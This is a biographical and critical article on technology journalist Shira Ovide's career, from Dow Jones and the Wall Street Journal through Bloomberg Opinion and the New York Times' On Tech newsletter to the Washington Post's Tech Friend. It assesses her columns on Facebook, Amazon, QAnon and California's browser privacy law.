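# Shira Ovide: from financial journalism to technology newsletters

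## Financial reporter and columnist: Dow Jones, The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, to 2020

Shira Ovide is an American journalist who covers the technology industry and who, from 2020, did so mainly in newsletters. She came to technology through finance. Before she gave readers advice about apps and gadgets, she had read corporate filings for Dow Jones, covered newspaper companies, led a blog about mergers and written columns about technology stocks. Her employers, with dates, are:

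- Dow Jones, the company that publishes The Wall Street Journal: its corporate filings bureau and Dow Jones Newswires, until 2008
- The Wall Street Journal: media reporter, then lead writer of the blog Deal Journal (2010–2012), then technology reporter in San Francisco (2012–2015)
- Bloomberg: columnist for Bloomberg Gadfly from late 2015, and for its successor, Bloomberg Opinion, from 2018 to 2020
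- The New York Times: the newsletter On Tech, 2020–2022
- The Washington Post: from October 2022, the personal technology team known as the Help Desk, and its newsletter The Tech Friend

In these jobs she moved from news reporting to commentary and then towards service journalism. A news reporter establishes what happened, shows where the information came from and leaves out her own opinion. A commentator argues, under her own name, for an interpretation of facts that are mostly already public. Service journalism helps readers decide or do something, such as change a setting or avoid a scam. When a social network has a bad quarter, the reporter gives the revenue and the fall in the share price, the commentator says whether the company is in trouble, and the service journalist might explain how to save your photos and leave the network.

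The Gerald Loeb Awards, a leading set of American prizes for business journalism, have separate categories for reporting and commentary. Talking Biz News' *2019 Loeb Award finalists are announced* (2019) lists Ovide's columns under commentary, a series in The Atlantic on how Amazon is changing America under beat reporting, and a Los Angeles Times project on the hidden cost of high-interest installment loans under personal service. Ovide's own work does not always fit such categories. The post people remember from her time at Deal Journal, a news blog, is a joke, and one of her best-received opinion columns contains little opinion.

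### From corporate filings to Deal Journal

Ovide graduated in 1998 from Haverford College in Pennsylvania, where she studied political science, and earned a master's degree at Columbia University's journalism school. Roush's notice on the trade site Talking Biz News, *Bloomberg News hires reporter, editor for Gadfly*, also lists an internship at The Star-Ledger of Newark and a job in the Dow Jones corporate filings bureau in Washington. Publicly traded American companies must file their accounts and notices of important events with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Filings reporters read these documents for news the companies have not publicized.

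Many years later, on a panel for Haverford students, she described two kinds of good journalist. Some are good at getting people to tell them secrets. Others are socially awkward but "can dig into legal documents or Security and Exchange Commission filings", according to Haverford magazine's *Talking Journalism*, and find things the first group never does. She did not place herself in either group, but her Bloomberg columns rely far more on published figures than on information given in confidence.

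At Dow Jones Newswires, the company's real-time news service, she covered media companies for nearly two years, until 2008. She then covered newspapers, magazines, media conglomerates and issues involving the press for the Journal. Biographical notes disagree on whether she spent "nearly" or "more than" a decade at the two. The Newswires media beat must have begun around 2006, and she left the Journal in the autumn of 2015, a little over nine years later. That fits the "nearly a decade" in a 2022 memo by three Post editors, reprinted in Talking Biz News' *Washington Post hires Ovide as help desk strategy editor*. Including her time at the filings bureau, for which Roush gives no dates, could easily bring the total to more than ten years.

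From 2010 to 2012 she was lead writer of Deal Journal, the Journal's blog on mergers, Wall Street and corporate finance. The Reformed Broker's *Memo to WSJ DealJournal re: Facebook/Goldman*, a response from a finance blogger, addresses two other contributors, who had been arguing in their columns, Mean Street and Dealpolitik, over whether a deal between Goldman Sachs and Facebook was fair. Ovide's best-known post of the period was about the same deal.

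### Goldman Sachs and the Nigerian prince

In early January 2011, news leaked that Goldman Sachs was investing $450 million of its own money in Facebook, then a private company, and planned to sell up to $1.5 billion of Facebook stock to rich clients. The deal valued Facebook at $50 billion. Clients needed a net worth of at least $10 million and had to invest at least $2 million for at least two years, according to terms that the Journal reported and Primack (2011) repeated in *Is Goldman forgetting someone on Facebook deal?*

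Goldman planned to have the clients invest through a fund that owned only Facebook shares and would count as a single Facebook shareholder. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, explained that a company with more than 499 shareholders had to make detailed financial disclosures, and that the fund would let Facebook take money from many more than 499 people while staying under the limit.

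Deal Journal compared an email from Goldman Sachs to its clients with a "Nigerian prince" message, an old fraud in which a stranger offers a share of a hidden fortune and later asks for fees to release it. On 7 January, IndustryWeek's *Goldman Sachs, Facebook, Nigerian Princes and Enron* (2011) reprinted passages from both and asked readers to tell which was which. Goldman's banker wanted to discuss "a highly confidential and time sensitive investment opportunity" in a company he could not name until the client agreed to keep everything "strictly confidential". The fraudster asked for the reader's "strictest confidence" in a matter "utterly confidential and top sectret" [sic]. Both messages mention a "transaction" and insist on secrecy, though Goldman's email said the purpose was to raise capital. Only the fraudster flattered the reader, professing confidence in the reader's ability and reliability.

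In their memo, the Post's editors credit Ovide with the comparison, writing that she "highlighted the eerie similarities" between the two texts. IndustryWeek credited Deal Journal and named no author, so the attribution to her depends on the memo, which is favorable to her but specific. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Investing in Facebook…Goldman-style*, published the same week, another writer also made the joke, quoting Goldman's email and remarking that any resemblance to a Nigerian scam was coincidental.

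The joke was fair about how little buyers were told, and it did not accuse Facebook of fraud. The email sounded crooked partly because of the law. Companies that sell shares privately are exempt from most disclosure rules, and in return the SEC barred them from soliciting the general public, so a bank in Goldman's position had good reason to be discreet. But the secrecy also kept buyers from information that mattered to them. David Wessels, a finance professor at Wharton, told the school's magazine that he found it "a little scary" to see such a valuation on a company few people knew much about. Recipients of the email had to make a promise before they learned the company's name, and investors were asked for $2 million on little information.

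On 17 January Goldman shut its American clients out of the offering but kept it open to foreigners. AFP's *US clients excluded from Facebook offering* (2011) reported the bank's concern that so much press coverage might prevent it from completing a private sale properly under American law. Goldman said that nobody, including the SEC, had required the change. Primack's *Goldman Sachs: We're blaming you for Facebook mess, but we know it was us* (2011) described the rule at issue as one the SEC rarely enforced. Steven Davidoff, a law professor, told Knowledge at Wharton that he thought the deal had been legal and that Goldman "blinked" to spare its reputation an investigation. Deal Journal's joke was a small part of the press coverage Goldman complained of, which the leak had set off days earlier.

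The offer turned out to be a good investment. In July 2018, even on its stock's worst day up to then, Facebook was worth more than $500 billion, ten times Goldman's valuation. Ovide, by then a columnist, wrote about that day too.

### Gadfly and Bloomberg Opinion

In 2012 she moved to the Journal's San Francisco bureau. There she covered companies such as Microsoft and Twitter, along with business software, cloud computing and social media (Roush, 2019, *Bloomberg's Ovide named finalist in columnist competition*). Bloomberg hired her away in October 2015 for Gadfly, a site for short business commentary that opened the next month with about two dozen journalists.

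*Bloomberg Gadfly debuts on Sunday* (Roush, 2015), citing a report by Joe Pompeo of Politico, described quick pieces of 400 to 800 words, most with charts, that went to Bloomberg Terminal subscribers 15 minutes before they appeared free on the web. The Terminal is the company's expensive data service for financial professionals, so a Gadfly columnist's first readers were people who might trade on what she wrote and who often had the raw numbers on another screen. She could add a comparison they had not made, or a verdict.

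Bloomberg announced in January 2018 that it would fold Gadfly and its general commentary site, Bloomberg View, into Bloomberg Opinion. In *Bloomberg to combine Gadfly, View into one site*, Roush (2018) quoted the executive editor, Tim O'Brien, who denied that anyone was restricting Gadfly and said that writers from both sites would become Bloomberg Opinion columnists.

Other outlets reprinted her columns, including the English site of the Arab newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Of twenty listed there from 2017 to 2019, eleven have Facebook, Instagram or Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, in the headline. The paper's editors chose which columns to run, so the list is only a rough guide to what she covered. She wrote in the first person and showed her feelings. At the start of one column, she says she has fallen out of love with technology after writing about the industry for much of the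 decade, and adds that she was never a gadget nerd.

### Facebook's bad quarter

Around mid-2018, Ovide compared the prices of three internet companies relative to their earnings, in a column that ThePrint republished as *There are weird things happening with Twitter and Facebook stocks*. A higher multiple of earnings means that investors have already paid for more growth. Facebook's multiple had always been higher than that of Alphabet, Google's parent, which made sense because Facebook was growing twice as fast and had higher profit margins. By that summer the gap had closed. Ovide attributed this partly to fear of regulators and to the cost of cleaning up Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy had harvested its users' data. She wrote that the discount might pass or might be Facebook's "new normal".

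Twitter's enterprise value (the market value of its stock, minus cash, plus debt) was 2,074 times its net income over the past year. "Allow me to provide a sophisticated analysis: That is bonkers," Ovide wrote. She then tried a more favorable measure, earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, but Twitter's enterprise value was still 55 times that figure, compared with 21 times for Facebook. She also disclosed that Bloomberg produced a video news network for Twitter.

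Ovide's Bloomberg Opinion column *Facebook's Financial Facade Develops Cracks* appeared on 25 July 2018, the day Facebook published its second-quarter results. Revenue had risen 42 percent from a year earlier, a strong result for most companies but Facebook's slowest growth since 2015. It also fell short of analysts' average estimate for the first time in three years. Costs were growing faster than sales, and the number of daily users in the United States and Canada had stopped rising. Executives expected future operating margins, the share of revenue left after running costs, to be about ten percentage points below what analysts had assumed. Ovide called this an "utter disaster for investors", allowed that the quarter "could be a blip", and concluded that Facebook's machine for producing revenue, profit and users "may finally be running out of steam".

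Facebook's forecast hurt its stock more than its results did. Stratechery's *Facebook Lenses*, a rival analysis, describes a drop of about 8 percent on the revenue figure and a larger one only after the finance chief began discussing the future. Ovide put the after-hours fall at 24 percent. *Facebook shares sink on perfect storm of bad news* (2018) reports that the stock closed the next day down 19 percent, at $176.26 a share, wiping out some $100 billion. Bloomberg Opinion's evening digest put the loss at $120 billion and included a drier view from Ovide's colleague Matt Levine, that being able to lose that much in a day was itself a feat almost no other company could match.

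Ovide had already filed a second column before that close, *How Facebook Went So Wrong So Fast*, which compares four possible explanations. Facebook might have failed to warn investors. Investors might have ignored its warnings, since the company had said for months that costs could rise by as much as 60 percent that year. Facebook might have been lowballing its forecasts, as it did in late 2016 when it warned of a "meaningful" slowdown that barely showed up. Or things might have been going wrong in ways the company had not expected.

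She leaned towards the last because user growth, revenue growth and the margin forecast had all deteriorated at once. Facebook had prepared investors for a possible loss of users in Europe, where new privacy rules had come in, but had not warned them of a stall in North America, where it earned most of its money. It had also raised the number of ads on Instagram almost to the level of the main site, which she said "smells like fear".

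About half of this proved correct the next year. Facebook's revenue grew 27 percent in 2019, far below the old pace, so the slowdown lasted. The operating margin fell to 34 percent from 45 percent in 2018, almost exactly as executives had forecast, but much of that drop came from a $5 billion federal privacy penalty. Without it, the margin would have been about 41 percent. These results suggest that Ovide gave too little credit to the theory that executives were lowballing, and that "run aground", her phrase on the first evening, was too strong for a company still growing by a quarter a year. She called Facebook "a superpower" that autumn in a column about political advertising.

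### How big is Amazon?

Two weeks after the Facebook columns, Ovide (2018) wrote about Amazon and antitrust in Bloomberg Businessweek. Critics from President Trump to the left-leaning Open Markets Institute wanted to use antimonopoly law against the company, which replied that it was a small player in American retail. Ovide explained how each side could cite a figure to support its case.

Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Amazon had sold about $300 billion of merchandise in 2017, and the company said that two-thirds of its revenue came from the United States. That implied American sales of roughly $200 billion, or about 5 percent of US retail spending excluding cars, car parts, restaurants and bars. Walmart had about 10 percent. Of online spending alone, the research firm EMarketer expected Amazon to take 49 percent in 2018 and eBay, in second place, 6.6 percent. Ovide wrote that whether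 5 percent was a lot "is in the eye of the beholder". She added that Amazon was growing about four times as fast as American retail, and that at that rate its share could reach 6 percent within the year.

Some of Ovide's figures held up better than others. In June 2019 EMarketer cut its estimate of Amazon's share of online sales for that year from 47 percent to 37.7 percent, Fortune (2019) reported, after Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, disclosed for the first time how much of the site's sales came from independent merchants. The critics' strongest figure had therefore probably been too high when she published it, though she could not have known that.

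*What's Amazon's market share?* (Evans, 2019) gives a figure close to Ovide's, about 6 percent for 2018, but uses a narrower definition of retail. Evans divided the same $200 billion by a smaller total, $3.6 trillion, because he also excluded gasoline stations. Adding back their $511 billion to match her definition lowers Amazon's share to just under 5 percent, with no sign of the rise she had projected. Either her estimate for 2017 was a little high or his for 2018 was a little low. The point of her column still holds up well, since whether gasoline stations are counted changes Amazon's share by most of a percentage point.

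The column was one of two on Amazon that earned her an honorable mention in the National Society of Newspaper Columnists' 2019 contest, in the category for large print publications. The judges praised columns that "raise intriguing questions about when and whether enough growth is enough" (National Society of Newspaper Columnists, *And the 2019 Columnist Contest Winners Are…*, 2019). She was also one of four finalists for the Loeb Award in commentary, which Andy Kessler of The Wall Street Journal won (UCLA Anderson School of Management, 2019). In 2020 she left Bloomberg for The New York Times to write a newsletter.

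## On Tech at The New York Times, 2020 to 2022

Ovide wrote On Tech, a weekday email newsletter about how technology affects people's lives, from the spring of 2020 until September 2022. The Times began preparing it before the pandemic and in January 2020 chose Hanna Ingber, the editorial director of its Reader Center, as editor (Roush, *NY Times names Ingber editor for tech newsletter*, 2020).

On Tech replaced an older newsletter, Bits. On Friday 27 March, the Times announced at the top of Metz's *Straining the Internet* (2020), an edition of Bits, that the newsletter would become "On Tech With Shira Ovide" the next week. Readers had until Monday to unsubscribe, which suggests a launch on 30 March. The Post's editors later wrote, in the memo that Talking Biz News reprinted, that Ovide "helped launch" the newsletter as well as writing it.

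The Times offered On Tech every weekday in April 2020, and *Tech Can't Fix It* (2021), the web version of an August 2021 edition, still offered it on that schedule. From September 2021, only Times subscribers received the newsletter, according to a notice above *How Amazon won shopping* (2021).

A couple of weeks after the launch, Ovide told The New York Times (2020), in one of its interviews with its own staff, that she had expected to write about powerful companies and the presidential election, but the newsletter had become "an all-coronavirus affair". She said her purpose was still to show people how technology was changing their work, friendships and behavior in ways they might not notice.

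### How an edition worked

*Amazon wins without even trying* (2020), the edition of Friday 31 July, had most of the newsletter's regular parts. Ovide opened with a short essay on Amazon's profits. She then asked readers to write in about one recent invention that made their lives easier, an idea she got from a man in Allentown, Pennsylvania, who was grateful for E-Z Pass, the electronic toll system. A second item covered antitrust law, and "Before we go" then linked to three articles by colleagues and competitors. The last part, "Hugs to this", was always something cheerful, this time a cat eating corn on the cob.

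She did most of her interviews by telephone. She relied heavily on the rest of the newsroom, and asked why she should write about digital privacy herself when she could talk to colleagues who had made it their life's work. Some editions were mostly conversation, such as *The Pandemic Feeds Tech Companies' Power* (2020), for which she discussed the subject on Twitter with Kara Swisher, a veteran technology journalist.

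At Bloomberg, Ovide had written three to five data-driven columns a week, according to a Talking Biz News notice of her departure from the Times, for readers who might trade on them. In On Tech, she did not write as if her readers were investors. Her essay on the largest profit in Amazon's history gives neither the amount nor the share price. When she did use a large number, she compared it to something more familiar. In August 2021, she wrote that shoppers were buying more than $600 billion of goods a year on Amazon, about what Americans had spent at restaurants and bars the year before.

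### A restaurant and its email list

*One Restaurant's Survival Guide*, the edition of 15 June 2020, is about whether technology was helping or hurting restaurants in the pandemic. Its evidence comes from a single case, that of Sara Conklin and her Mediterranean restaurant in Brooklyn, Glasserie. The essay is attributed to Ovide because it opens her newsletter.

Glasserie had done almost all its business in its dining room since it opened in 2013. When New York closed restaurants to sit-down customers in March 2020, Conklin used Square, the software that already recorded her orders, to set up a basic website, where she sold takeout meals and groceries, including onions and latex gloves. She also tried the delivery apps Seamless, Grubhub and DoorDash, but disliked their fees and service. One app took more than six weeks to update her menu photos.

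Email worked better. Glasserie had about 23,000 customer addresses and went from writing to them a few times a year to three to five times a week. Conklin said the messages annoyed plenty of people but also helped her find many of the restaurant's "core people". By June she had kept about half her former sales, but at lower margins because takeout customers spent proportionally less on alcohol. About 95 percent of those sales came through the restaurant's own website.

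Ovide concluded that technology had helped most where it brought diners to Glasserie directly. Conklin's own figures support this for Glasserie, since the apps accounted for only 2 or 3 percent of what it had sold before the pandemic. But Glasserie had seven years of customers to write to. A restaurant that opened in February 2020 would have had no such list and might have needed the apps, even though they were slow with photos.

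An old email list illustrates one of her favorite themes, which the Post's editors summarized as "the best technology is often the boring stuff". The second half of *A playbook for combating QAnon* (13 August 2020) applied it to gadgets. The best smartphone for most people, she wrote, "is the one they already own", and one of the best recent ideas in computing was the Chromebook, a cheap laptop that does little besides run a web browser. This was more advice to buyers than a theory of where good ideas come from. She was glad that companies kept making $1,400 phones she would not buy, because front-facing cameras and the sensors that now detect when someone has fallen first appeared in expensive models.

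### Amazon's record profit

The Amazon essay opened with the company reporting its largest profit ever, three months after Jeff Bezos had effectively declared that it would try to lose money. The heads of Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook had appeared before Congress that same week. Ovide asked whether such companies had become so powerful that nobody could beat them. Low (2020) reposted part of the essay in *Without Even Trying, Amazon Reaps A Fortune During the Pandemic* and credited her.

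As evidence, she noted that the United States had lost five years of economic growth in a matter of months, while the four companies mostly made money "hand over fist". Mark Zuckerberg had said that Facebook's advertising sales tended to rise and fall with the economy, but they were fine even after the economy collapsed. She concluded that the four appeared "as close to invulnerable as you can get". She also reminded readers that Nokia and Sun Microsystems had once seemed unbeatable, and that Facebook had since moved into Sun's old headquarters.

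Amazon's profit is weaker evidence that the company was invulnerable than Ovide suggested. People who could not safely go to shops bought things online, and any company can underestimate a surge in demand. Ovide partly conceded this, writing that the results mostly made sense in a pandemic. Facebook's advertising is a better example, since by Zuckerberg's own account it should have suffered. Low suggested that Amazon's dominance might prove "the seed of its undoing", but added that this would require a demand for political change that had not yet appeared on a similar scale.

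The second item in that edition was about antitrust law, which grew up around railroads and steel companies that could raise prices at will. Legal scholars were debating how it applied to companies whose products were free to use. Ovide pointed to two old-fashioned complaints about prices that Congress had neglected. A lawsuit claimed that Apple's commission of up to 30 percent on digital app transactions made iPhone apps more expensive. Some merchants said that Amazon punished them for listing goods at lower prices on other sites, which in effect raised prices elsewhere. Both companies had denied the allegations. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, told her that the price claims were legally the strongest potential antitrust case against Amazon, though dull material for a hearing.

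She returned to Amazon in August 2021, when it had probably passed Walmart as the largest retailer outside China. She asked how a company with blurry product photos and unreliable reviews had managed it. Juozas Kaziukėnas, founder of the research firm Marketplace Pulse, told her that Amazon might fail if it started today, since it did not necessarily have the best products or the lowest prices. Ovide credited convenience, habit and skill at moving merchandise, which had also made Sears and Walmart dominant in their day. This explanation is fuller than the one she gave in 2020, and less alarming, because Sears had the same advantages and still lost its place.

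The Post's editors also credited her with showing how technology companies "have become as influential as governments". In these editions she calls them "superpowers", and the power she describes comes largely from setting rules that others must follow, such as Apple's commission and Facebook's choice of which groups to recommend. During the pandemic, she wrote in *Our virtual pandemic year* (2021), restaurant owners, merchants and job seekers had come to depend on "digital middlemen" such as DoorDash, Amazon and Uber. Even public health relied partly on Apple and Google. *Can Our Phones Stop a Pandemic?* (2020) came out on the day they announced that they were building infection-tracking software into smartphones. Ovide later wrote that she was surprised the big companies had been "sensible and responsible" about it.

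### QAnon, and who is to blame for misinformation

QAnon is a false theory that child-molesting Satanists control powerful institutions. In August 2020, with believers poised to win elected office, Ovide asked what internet companies should do about it. Her evidence came almost entirely from one researcher, Zarine Kharazian of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, who recommended that the companies:

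- stop recommending groups that support QAnon
- limit or block influential accounts that promote it
- block links to QAnon websites and apps
- work together, as they already did against terrorist propaganda
- drop or shrink their lists of trending topics, or fill them with reliable information

Kharazian acknowledged that this would be difficult. QAnon believers had moved into groups about parenting and healthy living, so a company would have to understand what a group had become as well as know its name. Banning every mention of QAnon would reinforce the believers' story of information warfare and could silence harmless discussion.

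Six days later Facebook removed thousands of QAnon groups, pages and accounts, according to Marketplace's *Facebook shutting down QAnon accounts is a little too late* (2020). Nothing connects the removal to Ovide's newsletter, and other journalists already doubted that such measures were enough. Two weeks before Ovide's edition, Ohlheiser (2020) had described in *It's too late to stop QAnon with fact checks and account bans* how the theory was merging with health misinformation. That is a bigger problem for the part of Kharazian's plan that relied on blocking accounts than for her advice on recommendations.

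A year later Ovide put more weight on the audience. In *Tech can't fix it* (2021) she wrote that if Facebook did more about misleading posts, "it wouldn't erase the root causes of Americans' doubts about vaccines". Two days later she was a guest on the podcast Recode Media. The summary of Kafka's *NYT's Shira Ovide on the everything and nothingness of tech* (2021) lists among their topics her view that society is "more to blame" than social media when misinformation spreads. This goes further than her essay, which did not divide the blame.

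The two positions are compatible, because people can distrust vaccines for reasons older than Facebook, and Facebook can still introduce them to others who feel the same way. Calling either one "more to blame" is a guess without evidence of how much each contributes, and Facebook held much of that evidence. The same August edition links to a Times report that White House officials were annoyed at what they saw as Facebook's evasions when they tried to learn how online material was shaping views of the vaccines.

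She and Kafka also discussed the pros and cons of writing a popular newsletter. His title echoes her comment to the Times the year before that a subject which "means everything and nothing" was both an opportunity and a challenge. When she gave up the newsletter, she said she would miss hearing from readers.

### "Technology is not magic"

Ovide called this sentence a motto for her work. A version of it appeared in the newsletter's first week, above an item about Google Flu Trends in her *When Silly Start-Ups Falter, We All Lose* (2020). That project used billions of web searches to spot flu outbreaks, and its numbers were sometimes wildly wrong. The researchers she cited concluded that such data could supplement doctors' reports but not replace them.

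She applied the lesson to the coronavirus in *Technology will not save us* (29 April 2020). Phone tracking might be one useful tool, she wrote, but the country also needed widespread testing, tens of billions of dollars to isolate and compensate infected people, and perhaps a couple of hundred thousand workers to trace infections. Public debate had mostly been about whether tracking invaded privacy, but Ovide asked what would happen if the technology was "creepy" and also did not work.

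By August 2021 Ovide was applying the motto to climate change, inequality and crime, and she confessed to a "crisis of confidence in technology". Some of this is hard to dispute but not very informative, since no law or amount of money would fix those problems alone either. Her more interesting claim is that hope for a technical fix makes people put off harder decisions. She wrote that optimism about driverless cars had made some policymakers reconsider transit projects, and that industries might use the prospect of removing carbon from the air to justify delaying emissions cuts. But she did not name any transit project that had been dropped, and the point about carbon was a concern her colleagues had reported, so the claim is plausible but largely unproven.

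Ovide's argument also depends on what counts as technology. In 2020 she told the Times that "tech is really everything". On the pandemic's first anniversary she wrote that technology "often does not matter very much", and that the coronavirus vaccines had little to do with "what we think of as technology". Vaccines are technology in any ordinary sense, and they are the best counterexample to the idea that invention can do little in a crisis. Her claim is much easier to defend if it is only about apps and websites.

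Cahn and Selinger, writing in The Washington Post, took that anniversary edition as a sign of how many people had stayed optimistic about technology, and thought she had tempered her criticism. Their reading fits the opening, where she is grateful for video calls and online groceries, but the rest is about unequal internet access, dependence on large companies and what technology did not do.

In the most developed response, *Tech Can't Fix the Problems in Healthcare*, Bellard agreed with Ovide and applied a column she wrote about cars to medicine. He wrote that investors were pouring money into digital health, but that better software would not get equal care for people with poor insurance or none. He added that only about 20 percent of people's health comes from the health care they receive, so cleaner water, better food and more exercise would do more good than most medical spending. That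 figure strengthens her case against relying on apps, but it is just as much an argument against relying on doctors and hospitals.

### The end of On Tech

Ovide's last edition, *A Goodbye to Readers and a Reflection*, appeared on 8 September 2022. Her main example was health care, and she quoted the writer Libby Watson on the limits of Amazon's plans to make getting care as convenient as shopping. Ovide wrote that Americans pay more than people in other rich countries for worse results, and that a better app would not change that. She still wanted "digital dreamers and tinkerers, even if they go off the rails sometimes".

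Ovide told readers that the newsletter would be "taking a hiatus". That November Brian X. Chen, who had contributed headphone advice to the Glasserie edition, announced that his Times column, Tech Fix, would shift from solving device problems to covering technology's effect on society. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2022) quoted the announcement. The column's new focus was close to On Tech's old subject, and Ovide had just left for a job giving practical advice.

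In 2023 the Times reused the On Tech name for a five-part series billed as a way to become an expert on chatbots in five days. Denison University's *Tech- How to Become an Expert on A.I* (2023) recommended the series to the college's staff and students. The series included a glossary, quizzes and homework. For the homework, Denison's reviewer had a chatbot write flower-arranging instructions in the voice of Yoda.

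## The Tech Friend at The Washington Post, from 2022

Ovide started at The Washington Post on 3 October 2022, less than four weeks after her last edition of On Tech. She joined the paper's personal technology team, the Help Desk, as strategy editor, a new position. The team was about a year old and aimed to help people make sense of the technology in their lives. The editors who hired her wrote in a memo, published on Talking Biz News, that it also aimed to hold technology accountable and make it serve people as "consumers, citizens, workers and parents".

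Her main task was to launch, write and edit a newsletter with the team's five members. The editors also wanted her to work with other departments on new ways to present the Help Desk's journalism and personalities, including audio, video and live events.

In their welcoming memo, they mentioned that as a child she had avidly read Zillions, a consumer magazine for children from the publisher of Consumer Reports, and lightheartedly called this "a fitting start for a future Help Desk journalist". The magazine taught children to be careful shoppers, which is closer to the Help Desk's work than most of Ovide's previous work. Her Bloomberg columns had helped investors judge companies, while her new job was to help those companies' customers.

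### The promise to readers

The Tech Friend began on Tuesday 22 November 2022, seven weeks after Ovide joined the Post. Some sources date the launch to 2023, but 22 November was a Wednesday that year, and MediaPost reported in *'The Washington Post' Debuts Tech Newsletter* that the newsletter would appear on Tuesdays and Fridays.

In her launch note, which Talking Biz News quoted, Ovide promised to give readers "at least one tangible thing you can do to take command of technology" twice a week. She also offered to be their "conscience", prodding technology companies and their bosses to do better. She described herself as "a wise, slightly grumpy friend" who did not have all the answers, and she wanted the newsletter to be a conversation because readers were the experts on their own lives.

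On Tech had come out every weekday and often covered matters readers could do little about, such as Amazon's power over merchants. Each edition of The Tech Friend had to give readers something to do. Ovide kept some of the older purpose, promising to show "the context that is bigger than you" and to use the newsletter for "wrestling with the messiness of digital life" as well as for solutions. Yun-Hee Kim, the personal technology editor, described it more narrowly, telling MediaPost that it would give busy readers "quick, easy and digestible tips" on common problems, such as how to use technology more sustainably or reset their relationship with social media. She added that more than half of the Help Desk's readers were under 45.

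Anyone could check an edition for the promised practical step. The promise to prod companies is harder to check, because a company that improves a setting rarely credits the journalist who complained about it. A tip leaves readers to find the right menu and change the setting themselves, while successful pressure on the company would make the tip unnecessary.

Ovide had interviewed colleagues for her newsletter at the Times, but at the Post colleagues would also write for it, so an edition of The Tech Friend is not necessarily her work. Geoffrey Fowler, the Help Desk's columnist, was to write it three times a month, or about a third of the total at two editions a week. Four Help Desk reporters, Heather Kelly, Chris Velazco, Tatum Hunter and Danielle Abril, were also to contribute.

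### A browser setting for privacy

In October 2025, California governor Gavin Newsom signed a law about web browsers and privacy. Ovide explained it that week in a column, which the Daily Herald also ran as *A one-click button to protect your privacy is finally real*. The column combines the two elements she promised at launch, with advice that readers could follow the same day and an account of how companies had come under pressure to do better.

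Residents of California and 18 other states had a legal right to stop many of the bigger companies from selling their data or sharing it for targeted advertising. But they often had to fill out a complicated form for each company. Ovide wrote that few people would do all this work, and that readers could blame legislators or corporate lobbying for requiring it.

Her examples of the information at stake were mostly everyday details, such as an address, workout logs and every purchase of dog food. She also mentioned that data brokers, which package and sell personal information, had sold insurers data on people's driving habits. In *California’s Opt Me Out Act*, an article for the state's privacy agency, Mahoney (2026) gave a more worrying list that included health details, religious beliefs and immigration status.

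The remedy is a signal that the browser sends for the user. The developers of the version in use, Global Privacy Control, present it as a replacement for clicking the "Do Not Sell" link on every site. Once a user turns it on, the browser adds a short line of code to each request for a web page, and the website's software reads it. Where state law gives the signal force, the company must treat it as a formal request to opt out, without requiring the user to fill out a form.

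The signal blocks nothing, so it works only if companies obey it. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, largely failed because websites could ignore it. The California Consumer Privacy Act already required businesses to honor opt-out signals, but only a few small browsers, such as DuckDuckGo, Firefox and Brave, had volunteered to send the signal.

The new law, AB 566, therefore requires companies that make browsers to include a setting in every browser, on phones as well as computers, that sends an opt-out signal. They have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The law covers Google's Chrome, Apple's Safari and Microsoft's Edge. According to Mahoney, no other state had passed such a requirement. Newsom had vetoed a similar bill the year before, which Google and Apple disliked. Ovide reported that the weaker corporate opposition in 2025 surprised some of the consumer groups pushing for the law.

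AB 566 makes it much easier for Californians to use a right they already had. Ovide wrote that it would turn privacy rights in the state "from theoretical to tangible". The law also fits her earlier argument in On Tech against expecting technology to solve problems alone. Engineers had already built the signal, but most people would not have it in their usual browser until a legislature required it.

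Readers did not have to wait for 2027, or live in California, to try the signal. Ovide suggested several ways to start:

- Switch to DuckDuckGo or Brave, which send it automatically, or to Firefox, which needs a change in its settings.
- Add Privacy Badger, free software from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to Chrome, Firefox or Edge on a computer, or to Firefox or Edge on an Android phone.
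- Use Permission Slip, an app that helps people tell companies not to sell their information, or to delete it where they have that right. Some of its services cost money.

Permission Slip comes from Consumer Reports, whose publisher had produced Zillions. Finally, Ovide asked readers to consider supporting privacy laws in their own states, because California's protections had taken years of voter support, legislation and enforcement.

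This is good service journalism. The steps are specific, most take a few minutes, and Ovide says which browsers need a change in settings. The main gap is Safari, which did not work with Privacy Badger, so iPhone owners who wanted the signal would have to change browsers or, in California, wait for the law to take effect. Permission Slip could still help them, but one company at a time.

### What the signal does not reach

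Ovide twice called the protections imperfect, but the only reason she gave was that they differ between states. Some of the limits matter to anyone following her advice.

The signal restricts the sale and sharing of information, but a company can still collect it and use it for its own purposes. For example, a pet shop that obeys the signal can still record how often you buy dog food. Browsers send the signal only to websites, not to fitness apps on a phone, so it may often not cover workout logs, one of Ovide's own examples. She wrote that a one-time choice would "forever command" companies to keep quiet, which overstates how long the choice lasts, since someone who buys a new phone or changes browsers may have to turn on the setting again.

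People also have to know that the setting exists. The law requires browser makers to offer it, but Mahoney describes it as an option that users turn on themselves. Californians who never open their privacy settings will gain little from it, which is a good reason to publish columns like Ovide's.

Companies don't have to honor the signal in states without a broad privacy law. Ovide, who lives in one of those states, New York, wrote that "some national companies" honor it from everyone. She did not say how many, so her claim that any of these tools would be a significant improvement "for any American" is stronger than her evidence. The claim is much better supported in California, where companies must honor the signal.

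The signal also does not affect information that brokers already hold. Ovide pointed to a second California measure for that, an online form that residents could fill out once, from 1 January 2026, to have hundreds of brokers wipe their data "completely and repeatedly". The state opened the form on schedule, but Mahoney explains that brokers had until 1 August to begin using the system to delete data. A Californian who filled out the form on New Year's Day could therefore have waited seven months for the first deletions, a delay the column did not mention.

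Ovide quoted only Tom Kemp, the head of the state's privacy agency, who called the two measures "a powerful one-two punch". Mahoney notes that the agency had sponsored one of them, AB 566, but Ovide called the agency a "watchdog" and did not mention its sponsorship. She also did not give Google's or Apple's reasons for disliking the earlier bill. In 2020 she had also built her On Tech edition about QAnon around one researcher, but that researcher discussed the weaknesses of her own plan. The facts about the browser law do not depend on Kemp, but a critic might have raised some of these limits.

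### The cuts of February 2026

On 4 February 2026, the Post announced one of the largest cuts in its history. Executive editor Matt Murray told staff on a morning call that every newsroom department would be affected "to some degree", according to CJR's *A Dismantling of the Washington Post* (2026). The paper closed its sports department and books section, suspended the podcast Post Reports and reduced its foreign coverage.

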